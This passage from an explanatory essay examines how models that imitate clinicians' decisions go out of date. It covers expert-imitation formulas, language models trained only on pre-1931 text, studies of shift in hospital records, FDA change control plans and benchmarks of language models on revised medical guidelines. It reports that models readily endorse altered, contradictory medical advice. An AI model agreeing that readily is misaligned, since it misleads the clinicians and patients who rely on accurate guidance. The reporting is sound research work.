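The copied expertise contributes less to the result than one might think. Dawes compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random in size but sensible in direction, and with formulas that used equal weights. The table gives the average correlation of each with the true outcome.

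| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Experts chose what to measure and knew whether a higher value of each measure should raise or lower the prediction. With those two things settled, almost any weights work adequately, so a model that imitates experts loses little accuracy in ordinary conditions if its weights are somewhat wrong. But a medical reversal can change the direction of a measure, as NICE-SUGAR did for lower glucose in intensive care. A formula that keeps the old sign will then consistently count that measure in the wrong direction.

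Pooling experts does not remove errors that they all share. The average rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical individual. A formula fitted to that average did no better than the average itself, because averaging had already cancelled out the individual fluctuations. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that misconceptions shared by all the judges do not cancel. A model trained to imitate thousands of doctors averages out their individual differences but keeps the beliefs common in their period.

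Stable conditions also helped the formulas. In Goldberg's experiment, the new patients came from the same seven hospitals and clinics, and "psychotic" and "neurotic" kept the same meanings throughout. In 1980 the American diagnostic manual largely dropped neurosis as a category, and with it the distinction the formulas were built to make. In the equation, a change in the world lowers *G* for both judge and formula, but the judge can adjust her weights afterwards.

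Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book began this line of research, gave the standard example of a case that a formula misses. A formula based on a man's habits gives a high probability that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but the observer can see without statistics that this one matters.

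Clinicians can easily persuade themselves that they have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overruling a formula. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have outperformed it. When exceptions are scattered among individual patients, overruling the formula often does more harm than good. But when a drug fails in a trial, the exception applies to every patient on the drug at once, and a model with no input for the trial is then wrong about all of them.

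### Can a model learn to revise?

The strongest objection to this account is that past decisions include changes in practice as well as fixed habits. Hospital records show doctors giving up bevacizumab, taking up a new antibiotic or changing a dose after a warning. A model with enough information could therefore learn to imitate how experts revise their practice.

A model can learn how experts respond to new evidence if the developer trains it to estimate $p(a_t\mid x_t,H_t)$ instead of $p(a_t\mid x_t)$, where $H_t$ is everything the experts had seen by time *t*, including earlier results, published trials and official advice. Minimizing the log-loss still produces an average, but now over situations in which experts had seen similar evidence. If doctors usually stop using a drug after a large trial finds harm, the model can learn that pattern and apply it to a drug whose trial came out yesterday,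 as long as someone supplies the result.

Simulations by Hüyük and colleagues provide some support. The simulated decision-makers started out ignorant and learned from results that the researchers' method was not given. The method could use changes in their choices to estimate what they were learning. For the decision-maker that switched abruptly, its error in recovering the true priorities was 0.161, compared with 0.237 for a standard method that assumed no change. The two methods performed about equally (0.246 against 0.251) when the decision-maker learned the right priorities and later drifted away from them. A cruder method, which assumed that later decisions are better than earlier ones, did far worse than a uniform guess. Later patients may be sicker, so their results can be worse even while the decisions improve.

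To revise its beliefs as an expert would, a model needs more than the expert's past beliefs. *IBCB* (2024) describes an expert who follows a fixed rule for a batch of decisions and can then update it only by observing the results of the actions taken. A model meant to update while in use also needs those results, or a summary of them such as a trial report. Ordinary prescribing data omit the results of most treatments and do not record what the doctor had read.

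To teach a model when practice should change, the records would need dates, the evidence available on each date, the decisions before and after it, and many separate revisions. A hospital's ten million orders may include only a few dozen changes of practice, and each change counts roughly as one example, however many patients it affected. The 1,709 guideline revisions that Zeng and colleagues catalogued are a better start, but the training data would also have to include trials that rightly left practice unchanged, because a model trained only on revisions would learn that advice always changes.

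Even then, the examples would conflict. The hormone trial of 2002 and NICE-SUGAR both reported harm from a common treatment, but hormone prescriptions fell within months while tight glucose control continued. To predict both responses, a model would need information on news coverage and on whether patients could stop the treatment themselves.

A model that successfully imitated how experts revise their practice would make the same changes at the same pace. Trained on US intensive care units, it would have learned to keep tight glucose control even after the NICE-SUGAR trial. A developer can choose better examples, such as guideline panels, but the European Association of Urology panel took about nine months to drop sacituzumab govitecan. Imitation can therefore produce revision, but it depends on people to run the trials and change their minds first. The computer scientists David Silver and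 Richard Sutton want to end that dependence by having AI systems learn from the results of their own actions.

### Language models trained only on old text

Language models are the most likely to learn to revise, since their training text is full of people changing their minds. But that text also covers the revisions a researcher might want to test them on. If a model gives the right advice about hormone therapy, it may have reasoned from the trial, or the later guideline may have been in its training text. Several groups have avoided this problem by training models only on text from before a chosen year.

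Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They then used it to calculate how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were. The improbability rose for events after 1930, most of all in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, obtained a similar result with 2,344 events and several historical models. They also ran a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a control, since later events might be harder to predict merely because of the way people describe them. With that model, the improbability stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

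The 1930 model, called Talkie, also shows averaging over periods unusually clearly. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports asking it 100 times what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860, some 70 years before its latest training text. Asked for the current US president, it sometimes gave Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another answer was James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to follow him. Each answer fits a single period, as expected from a model that has learned a mixture of periods and draws from it anew each time.

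The 1860 figure has a second possible cause. To make the model conversational, Levine and colleagues trained it further on old reference books, including an etiquette manual from 1859, which may have shifted its answers toward an earlier period. Res Obscura found that the wording of a request also roughly set the period of the answer. Modern phrasing produced a 1920s style, while older phrasing produced an earlier one.

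Tests of whether a model can go beyond the period of its training data are at an early stage. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few working programs in Python, a language created decades after their last training text, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved a few of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting answer, a model called Talkie turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The historical models did far worse than modern models of the same design, though their scores rose slowly with model size. So new information in the prompt can take a model some way past its training data.

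Another project went further and changed the training itself. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes an attempt to make a model trained on text from before 1900 reason about observations that the physics of that time could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect. The developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying text to copy. Any revision the model learned to make therefore came from the reward, and someone had to select the contradictory observations for it.

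Collections of old text can also contain newer facts. An earlier version of Talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1930, because the filter had missed some later material. Luo and colleagues removed modern library stamps and catalogue notes from their scanned books but still considered it difficult to clean them completely. If a historical model appears to predict a change, its training text may have included a description of that change.

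The most useful models for studying changes in medical practice may be ones that researchers built for finance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of nineteenth-century Polish, describes ChronoGPT, a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Those years include both the hormone trial and NICE-SUGAR. Asking every version the same clinical question would show how many years of new text it takes to change the answer.

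## How fast clinical records go out of date as training data

Researchers can measure how quickly old records lose their value by training one model on older records and another on newer ones, then checking which better predicts what clinicians did later. Hospital orders suit this test because each one is timestamped and a large hospital produces millions of them. Two studies from Stanford University Hospital, published in 2016 and 2017, reported early measurements from a system that recommends orders.

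### Counting orders that occur together

Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, used a recommender that works like the lists on Amazon of what other customers also bought. It treats each patient's record as a timeline of items, such as diagnoses, test results, drugs and scans. For every pair of items, the program counts how many patients had both within 24 hours of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 1,000 patients and these are the counts for pneumonia and the antibiotic azithromycin:

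| | Azithromycin | No azithromycin |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60 | 40 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 |

Of the 100 patients with pneumonia, 60 received azithromycin, so the drug's score for that diagnosis is 60%. Ranking by this score, the positive predictive value, puts the most likely orders first, including blood tests that almost every inpatient has. To find orders more specific to a diagnosis, the program keeps those with an odds ratio above 1 and ranks them by how unlikely the association would be by chance. Azithromycin's odds ratio for pneumonia is (60 × 810) / (40 × 90) = 13.5. For a new patient, the recommender lists the orders most closely associated with the first items in the record.

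The 60% is the clinicians' average over the whole training period, so it has the problem that comes from pooling old and new practice. A prescription from 2009 counts as much as one from 2012, and the counts don't record whether the patient recovered. Later recommenders replaced the counts with neural networks but still predicted what clinicians would order. *ClinicNet*, for example, learned to predict clinicians' orders and their use of order sets from the records of 57,624 Stanford patients.

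### A recent month against an older year

The Stanford records covered more than 74,000 patients and contained over 11 million entries of about 27,000 kinds. Chen and colleagues dropped every kind that appeared fewer than 256 times, which removed about 89% of the kinds but only 5% of the entries. They also excluded routine orders such as vital signs, leaving 1,270 orders to recommend. In daily use, a cut-off like this would keep a new drug out of the recommendations until clinicians had ordered it a few hundred times.

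The team trained versions of the recommender on data from different years and tested them all on about 26,000 admissions in 2013. Each version received the first four hours of a patient's record and ranked the orders that might follow. The team compared the ranking with what clinicians ordered over the next 24 hours.

They measured AUC, precision and weighted recall. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher rank to an order clinicians placed than to one they did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of the top ten suggestions that clinicians went on to order. Weighted recall is the share of the actual orders that appeared in the top ten, with more credit for rare orders.

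| Training records from | 2009 | 2012 | 2011–2012 | 2009–2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Precision | 29.8% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 38.0% |
| Weighted recall | 2.4% | 13.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.5% |
| Patients | 10,727 | 12,503 | 21,901 | 34,812 | 11,278 |

Adding the three older years of records to those from 2012 nearly tripled the number of patients but made every measure slightly worse. Weighted recall fell the most with older data, from 13.4% with 2012 records to 2.4% with 2009 records. Rare and specific orders, where a clinician might most want help, therefore went out of date much faster than common ones. The 2013 column gives a rough upper limit, and the version trained on 2012 records came close to it.

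Staff turnover may explain part of the change. In each year from 2010 to 2013, between 29% and 41% of the clinicians who authorised orders had not done so the year before.

The 2017 study tested much shorter periods. A version trained on a single month of 2012 predicted the 2013 orders better than one trained on all twelve months of 2009, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.88, precision of 27% against 22%, and recall of 52% against 43%. Training on four years of records again did no better than training on the most recent year, unless the researchers gave older records less weight. The weighting that helped halved a record's weight about every four months.

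With a half-life of four months, an order from a year ago counts one-eighth as much as an order from today, and one from three years ago about 1/500 as much. For a half-life of *h* months, the weights of a long archive add up to *h* / ln 2 months of new records, which is 4 / 0.693 = 5.8 months here, so the four-year archive was about as useful as six months of new orders. This half-life is an average over all kinds of order at one hospital. It describes how well old orders predict new ones, and medical knowledge itself may last much longer.

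Even the version trained on 2009 records predicted the 2013 orders better than the hospital's hand-written order sets, which had an AUC of 0.81, precision of 16% and recall of 35%. Order sets also go out of date unless someone rewrites them. But the comparison favours the recommender, because both are scored on how well they match what clinicians ordered. If the people writing an order set deliberately left out a common but useless test, the order set would score lower.

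### Stable and unstable practice

To find out where practice had changed, Chen and colleagues listed the orders most associated with each common admission diagnosis, once from the 2009 records and once from the 2012 records. They compared the two lists using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If $A_k$ is the share of items that the top *k* of both lists have in common, then

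$$\text{RBO}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)\,p^{\,k-1}A_k$$

The weights shrink as *k* grows, so agreement near the top counts most. The parameter *p* is the chance that someone reading down the list continues from one item to the next. The team set it at 0.98, which means the reader gets through 50 items on average.

For chemotherapy, the top item differed between the two years, so $A_1$ = 0. The top two items in each year had one drug in common, so $A_2$ = 0.5, and the top ten had eight items in common, so $A_{10}$ = 0.8. Over the full lists, the score was 0.67, one of the highest in the study.

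| Reason for admission | RBO | Shared items in top ten | Prominent in 2009 | Prominent in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.67 | 8 | Cancer drugs, anti-nausea drugs | Mostly the same drugs |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 5 | Flu tests, isolation, the antiviral oseltamivir | Several antibiotics |
| Joint pain | 0.29 | 2 | Tests of joint fluid, a nerve block | An intravenous opioid, laxatives |

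Planned treatments with set protocols changed least. Practice for morbid obesity, which often involved planned surgery, scored 0.63 for stability, compared with 0.40 for heart failure. The recommender also predicted the 2013 orders better for diagnoses where practice had been more stable, with a correlation of 0.63 between stability and accuracy.

Pneumonia care changed between 2009 and 2012 because of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. In 2009 clinicians had good reason to test patients for flu, isolate them and give them oseltamivir, but by 2012 the pandemic had passed. The records gave the diagnosis as "pneumonia" in both years, so the change looks like concept shift. If they had always named the infection, much of the change would have been covariate shift, with fewer flu cases and more bacterial ones in 2012. The 2009 records could become useful again in another flu pandemic, but by then a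 four-month half-life would have reduced their weight to almost nothing.

The orders for joint pain illustrate that recent practice is not necessarily better. Three of the top six orders in 2012 were laxatives, which clinicians gave because intravenous opioids such as hydromorphone cause constipation. In 2009, tests for the cause of the pain had been more prominent. A recommender retrained on 2012 records would put laxatives at the top of its list, but the study gives no evidence that the change helped patients.

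The patients may have changed as well. "Joint pain" can cover a planned operation, a suspected infection or a flare of rheumatoid arthritis. Chen and colleagues thought medical teams had replaced surgeons as the main carers for many of these patients. They also stressed that common orders are not necessarily good ones.

### A scan of 242 medical events

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for the same kind of ageing on a much larger scale. They used claims from more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict whether each of 242 events would occur in the next three months: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal test results and 42 groups of procedures. These events enter the record only if a clinician examines, tests or treats the patient, though most are not strictly expert decisions.

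For each event, the team trained one model on the previous year's data, $f_{t-1}$, and another on the current year's, $f_t$, and tested both on the current year. They counted the older model as out of date if

$$\text{AUC}_t(f_t)-\text{AUC}_t(f_{t-1})>0.01$$

and chance was an unlikely explanation. By this standard, 98 of 1,010 comparisons (9.7%) showed a shift, and 62 of the 98 were in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic. In an ordinary year, most year-old models were about as good as new ones.

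The Stanford results are consistent with this, despite the four-month half-life. On 2013 admissions, the recommender trained on 2012 records had an AUC only 0.002 below that of the one trained on 2013 records, a gap Ji and colleagues considered too small to count. The version trained on 2009 records was 0.036 below. The best half-life may have been so short partly because a large hospital has so many new orders that a developer loses little by discounting the old ones. A small hospital would probably need a longer half-life.

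A model can be out of date for some groups of patients even when its average performance doesn't show it. In 93.0% of the comparisons, the researchers found at least one group for whom the older model was clearly worse. This is not surprising, since their algorithm searched for such groups, but they confirmed each one on data not used in the search.

Many hospitals would check a model by watching whether its accuracy falls from one year to the next. When Ji and colleagues tried this, the check flagged 72 shifts, but 35 of those did not count as shifts when the researchers compared old and new models on the same data. The check also missed 61 of the 98 shifts that this comparison had found. It missed the 2020 shift for colonoscopy because the old model's accuracy had risen, even though a model trained on 2020 data was much better.

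### Changes in care and changes in recording

Records can shift because clinicians treat patients differently or because staff record the same care differently. Ji and colleagues found 36 shifts before 2020, and 32 of them involved laboratory tests. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test and filed the results under a different name, which accounted for some of these shifts. A model trained in 2017 could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still be marked wrong because the result was filed under the new name. When the researchers merged six versions of the test into one event, the old and new models both reached an AUC of about 0.91.

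A much bigger recording change came in October 2015, when the United States replaced the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with the tenth, increasing the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) trained a model on claims up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. Its accuracy declined slowly, then fell sharply between October and December 2015. The team had already translated the old codes into new ones, but some had no clean equivalent. Codes for chronic ischaemic heart disease roughly doubled in frequency after the switch, a rise far too sudden to reflect a change in the disease itself.

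In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found a similar break in a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019. They trained a model on each year's records to predict deaths in hospital, then tested each model on every year. The models did best on years that used the same edition of the codes as their training year, even though the team had grouped the codes into broad chapters. The researchers warn that the data may exaggerate the break, because the hospital had blurred the dates to protect patients and an admission's year could be off by one.

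Clinicians can also change what they measure, or when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of shift. Suppose doctors once ordered a lactate test only for patients who looked very ill and now order it for everyone. Having a result on record is then no longer a warning sign. The patients and their illnesses haven't changed, but a model that uses only the recorded data is subject to both covariate shift and concept shift.

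The pandemic affected recording in much the same way. In the 2020 claims, diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol fell, while prescriptions for drugs that treat them rose. Patients were probably just as ill, but they made fewer routine visits where a clinician would have recorded the diagnosis.

Other shifts look more like changes in care. Among people with congestive heart failure, the share who had an inpatient consultation within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, a much steeper fall than among all insured people (0.52% to 0.35%). But claims record only billed services, so a change in billing could produce the same drop. Sometimes care and recording change together. *dashi* (2026), a paper on software for tracking dataset shift, describes an emergency call service in the Valencia region of Spain that changed both its protocols and its storage system at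 the end of 2014, and models trained only on the earlier calls generalised worst.

The right fix depends on whether recording or clinical practice has changed. After a change in recording, a developer can translate the old records and keep the clinical experience in them. Translation does not help after a revision to practice, because the old decisions are no longer right. Giving more weight to recent records treats both cases alike. In late 2015, it would have discounted many good decisions because they were recorded with old codes.

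### Keeping a model close to current practice

Scheduled retraining is the simplest remedy, and imitation models have an advantage because they train on clinicians' orders, which a hospital has almost immediately. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, had to wait three months to learn whether a predicted event had happened. A hospital could retrain an order recommender every month, and the Stanford results suggest that one month of orders would be enough for common conditions. Monthly retraining is harder for rarer conditions, since some of the diagnoses that Chen and colleagues compared may have had as few as 36 admissions a year, or three a month.

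Recency weighting keeps some of the older cases. With a four-month half-life, the records for a diagnosis with 36 admissions a year are equivalent to about 17 fresh cases, and the top recommendation changes about four months after all clinicians switch. A developer could also use rank-biased overlap as a guide to set a longer half-life for chemotherapy than for pneumonia.

Another approach gives more weight to older records that resemble newer ones. Lee and colleagues used three months of records from after the ICD switch to reweight the earlier ones. For heart failure, this improved their main measure of precision by 0.002 to 0.018 in four types of neural network. Ji and colleagues tried a related method on a model that predicted headaches in 2020, and it reduced the AUC from 0.616 to 0.611. Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of patients, but it cannot add examples of decisions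 that clinicians had not yet made when the records were written.

Giving the headache model a longer patient history improved it more than retraining did. The 2019 version used 30 days of each patient's history and had an AUC of 0.616 on 2020 data, while a version retrained on 2020 data reached 0.634. With a full year of history, the 2019 version reached 0.678 without any new training data, probably because a year of records still contains useful information about patients who have skipped recent visits. Ji and colleagues still judged that the longer history had failed to remove the shift, because a 2020 model with the same inputs reached 0.692.

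Drift monitoring means watching for signs of a shift and acting when one appears. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patients and the alert was giving false warnings. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested whether a shift could be detected from the data alone, before anyone trains a model. They sorted the years into two groups by how similar the records were, and these largely matched the groups in which models performed alike. But they had only 12 years of data, and one event, the change of codes, dominated them, so the result is little evidence that the method detects smaller shifts.

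Some developers instead train models to rely on patterns that hold in every period. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, compared such methods with ordinary training on intensive-care records. In their illustration of 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, a model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did in 2008 to 2010. A model trained in the ordinary way on records from 2008 to 2016 missed about as many cases as one trained with a method that also used 1,500 unlabelled records from the new period.

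Ji and colleagues found that a model lost accuracy when they limited it to features whose relationship with the predicted event had stayed the same. In an imitation model, this limit would also remove features that reveal how practice has changed.

Pretraining on large collections of health records may make models more robust to change over time, as it did in a 2023 study that Ji and colleagues cite. But *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* found that all the models it tested became less accurate as the gap from the 1999–2000 reference period grew. It compared established heart-risk formulas with machine-learning models, including BEHRT, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on health records. The machine-learning models lost more accuracy than the formulas, although BEHRT's risk estimates remained the best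 calibrated.

When the target is clinicians' decisions, all these remedies aim to match what clinicians now do, whether or not it helps patients. A retrained recommender scores better for copying a new habit, even a harmful one. A drift monitor would have raised no alarm while US intensive care units kept to tight glucose control after the NICE-SUGAR trial, but it would have flagged any unit that promptly gave it up. Copying only the clinicians whose patients do best is not enough either, since a study summarised by Stanford Health Care found that recommenders trained on low-mortality clinicians matched guidelines no better than those trained on all clinicians.

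### Updating a medical model after its release

Manufacturers cannot always retrain a medical model when practice changes. In the United States, many models that help diagnose or treat patients count as medical devices, which usually need FDA authorisation before sale. Most early ones were "locked", meaning the same input always produced the same output until the manufacturer released a new version. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that retrained its model monthly would need twelve submissions a year if each retraining counted as such a change.

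In April 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future updates in its original application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without applying again. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their effects.

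Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan should cover how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. Software may apply the updates automatically, or people may review each one. When another company seeks clearance by comparing its product with an updated device, it has to use the version that existed before the updates. This prevents small changes from gradually lowering the standard for later products.

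These rules do not cover every order recommender, because US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Regulators are still deciding how to handle models that generate text. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. An international forum of device regulators has published its own guidance on change control plans for software (Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*).

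A change control plan suits gradual improvement better than a sudden revision. A manufacturer can promise to retrain a model every three months and release the new version only if it passes a set test. But if the test's answers predate a revision, a model that has learned the new advice will score lower. For example, a test based on oncologists' decisions from early 2024 would penalise a model that had stopped recommending sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer. The plan therefore needs a way to update the test, and someone with the authority to decide that the old answers are wrong.

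## What language models do when medical guidance is revised

A language model can use a new guideline without being retrained if a doctor or a search program puts it into the prompt. Companies already sell products that work this way. Kaul and Khurshid name OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Healthcare as services designed to cite authoritative documents such as guidelines.

A recent change in blood-pressure treatment shows what can still go wrong. In 2025 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which they recommend drugs for mildly raised blood pressure from 10% to 7.5%. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old man whose risk is 8.4%. His doctor would recommend only lifestyle changes under the old guideline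 but would add a drug under the new one.

A language model could get this man's treatment wrong in four ways. Its training text may end before the new guideline came out. The text may include the guideline but far more pages that repeat the 10% threshold. If the model searches for documents, it may find an old one. Or it may have the new guideline in its prompt but apply only part of it, such as recommending the drug but leaving out the lifestyle changes. Newer training text would not stop a search from returning an old document, and the model could still apply only part of the guideline after a better search.

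### Answers from memory

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, updates many of them as new trials come in. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and labelled its conclusion as supported, refuted or not enough information. Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the questions at least once, and the verdict had changed for 512. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence supported a small benefit.

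Eight models answered the questions without any documents. On the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, they gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. GPT-4o gave it 39.4% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence that the models recalled outdated guidance than they seem. With three verdicts to choose from, a model that guessed at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 237 of the 512 outdated verdicts, or 46%, because that was the most common outdated verdict. Against the latest verdicts, the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 26 to 35 out of 100, while random guessing would score about 33. The models did not reliably reproduce either the outdated or the latest verdicts. Their explanations are better evidence that they recalled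 outdated guidance, because they often cited reviews that were a decade old.

Gaps in the models' training data cannot explain most of the errors, because that data ran into 2023 and the great majority of the latest verdicts were older than that. Vladika and colleagues suspected that older reviews outweighed newer ones in the training data. To check, they counted how often each review's title appeared in the published training text of OLMo 2. The counts fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, and OLMo 2 also gave the fewest outdated answers of the models tested.

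Later models do better on a similar test. Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on real differences between editions of guidelines. Each question offered the current answer, the outdated answer, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the current answer 54.9% of the time and the outdated one 25.3%.

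Models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop for those published after a model's training text ended. This may be partly because a guideline's content often exists before the guideline is published. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) also found models following guidelines that came out after the models' release. A review of 20 such cases found recommendations carried over from an earlier edition. Advice in a 2025 guideline on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery closely resembled that in a 2019 consensus paper.

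Models have more trouble with dates, and can often give the current advice without being able to tell when it became current. When Guan and colleagues asked what an older edition had recommended, accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its level for current advice. They also gave the models the old and new statements and asked whether each agreed with the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one in the right year in 3.6% of cases. In 12.7% it chose the new statement for every year, including years before anyone had recommended it, and in 78.2% its answers followed no consistent pattern.

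### Agreeing with both versions

Doctors and patients may describe a treatment and ask whether it is right, instead of asking an open question. A model can then endorse the new advice in one conversation and the old advice in the next. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* measured how often this happens.

Wu and colleagues took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025. They wrote an "outdated" version of each that contradicted it by changing an age limit, a threshold, a treatment or the strength of the advice. A language model then worked each of the 390 statements into 11 patient stories, one neutral and ten that each added a factor such as the patient's income or a self-diagnosis. In each of the resulting 4,290 scenarios, the model under test had to endorse or reject the advice.

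GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. The overall score is the average of the two rates, so a model that endorsed every recommendation would score 50%. GPT-4o scored highest of the seven models, at 65%.

The team also calculated a conflict ratio:

$$\text{conflict ratio}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the model endorsed both versions}}{\text{pairs in which it endorsed at least one}}$$

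GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current versions and 60.5% of the altered ones, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least 50.5% of the pairs (90 + 60.5 − 100). Ministral-8B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest ratio, 0.34, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

The test measures how readily a model agrees with a plausible medical statement, not whether it remembers outdated guidance. Wu and colleagues invented the altered recommendations, so most of them probably never appeared as official advice in the models' training data. Agreeing so readily is a problem in its own right when a doctor asks a model whether she should still follow the rule she learned in training.

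### When the revision is in the prompt

The most detailed test of models that already have the new guidance is ChronoEvo, which Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026. They started from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled and kept only pairs in which the later document clearly revised the earlier one. They had the full text of both editions for 379 pairs. GPT-5 compared the editions in each pair and extracted 1,849 candidate revisions, then checked each revision against the sources in a separate pass. This left 1,709 revisions in the test.

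The team set up three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model received only the clinical topic and a request for current advice. In the prior-only condition, it also received the old recommendation and its date. In the full-evidence condition, it received the old recommendation, the supporting passages from the new guideline, both dates, and an explicit instruction to update the old advice. None of the prompts included the correct new recommendation itself.

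The full-evidence condition gives the model a lot of help, because someone has already found the right guideline, picked out the relevant passages and told the model that something has changed. Zeng and colleagues graded answers from this condition only, so their results do not show how many of the revisions a model would have known without that help.

The grader, GPT-5, judged each answer on several points. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new advice, and it fully applied the revision if it included every clinically important part of it. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models.

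| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully applied. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested. Larger models were better on the whole, but within a model family, the larger models did not have a significantly smaller gap. MedGemma's medical training gave it no obvious advantage.

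The gap between recognising a revision and fully applying it was widest for replacements, in which a guideline substitutes one piece of advice for another. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of replacements and fully applied 41.1%. It fully applied 72.0% of removals, such as the withdrawal of the advice on sacituzumab govitecan. Removals may be easier because the model only has to drop the old advice, whereas a replacement also requires it to state the new advice in full. However, the test included only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the differences across all 12 types of revision together could have arisen by chance (p = 0.068).

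### Omissions outnumber old advice

Few of the incomplete answers repeated the old recommendation. Qwen3-4B did not fully apply 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of all its answers kept outdated content and 4.5% combined incompatible parts of the old and new advice. Even if no answer did both, these errors would account for only about a quarter of the incomplete answers.

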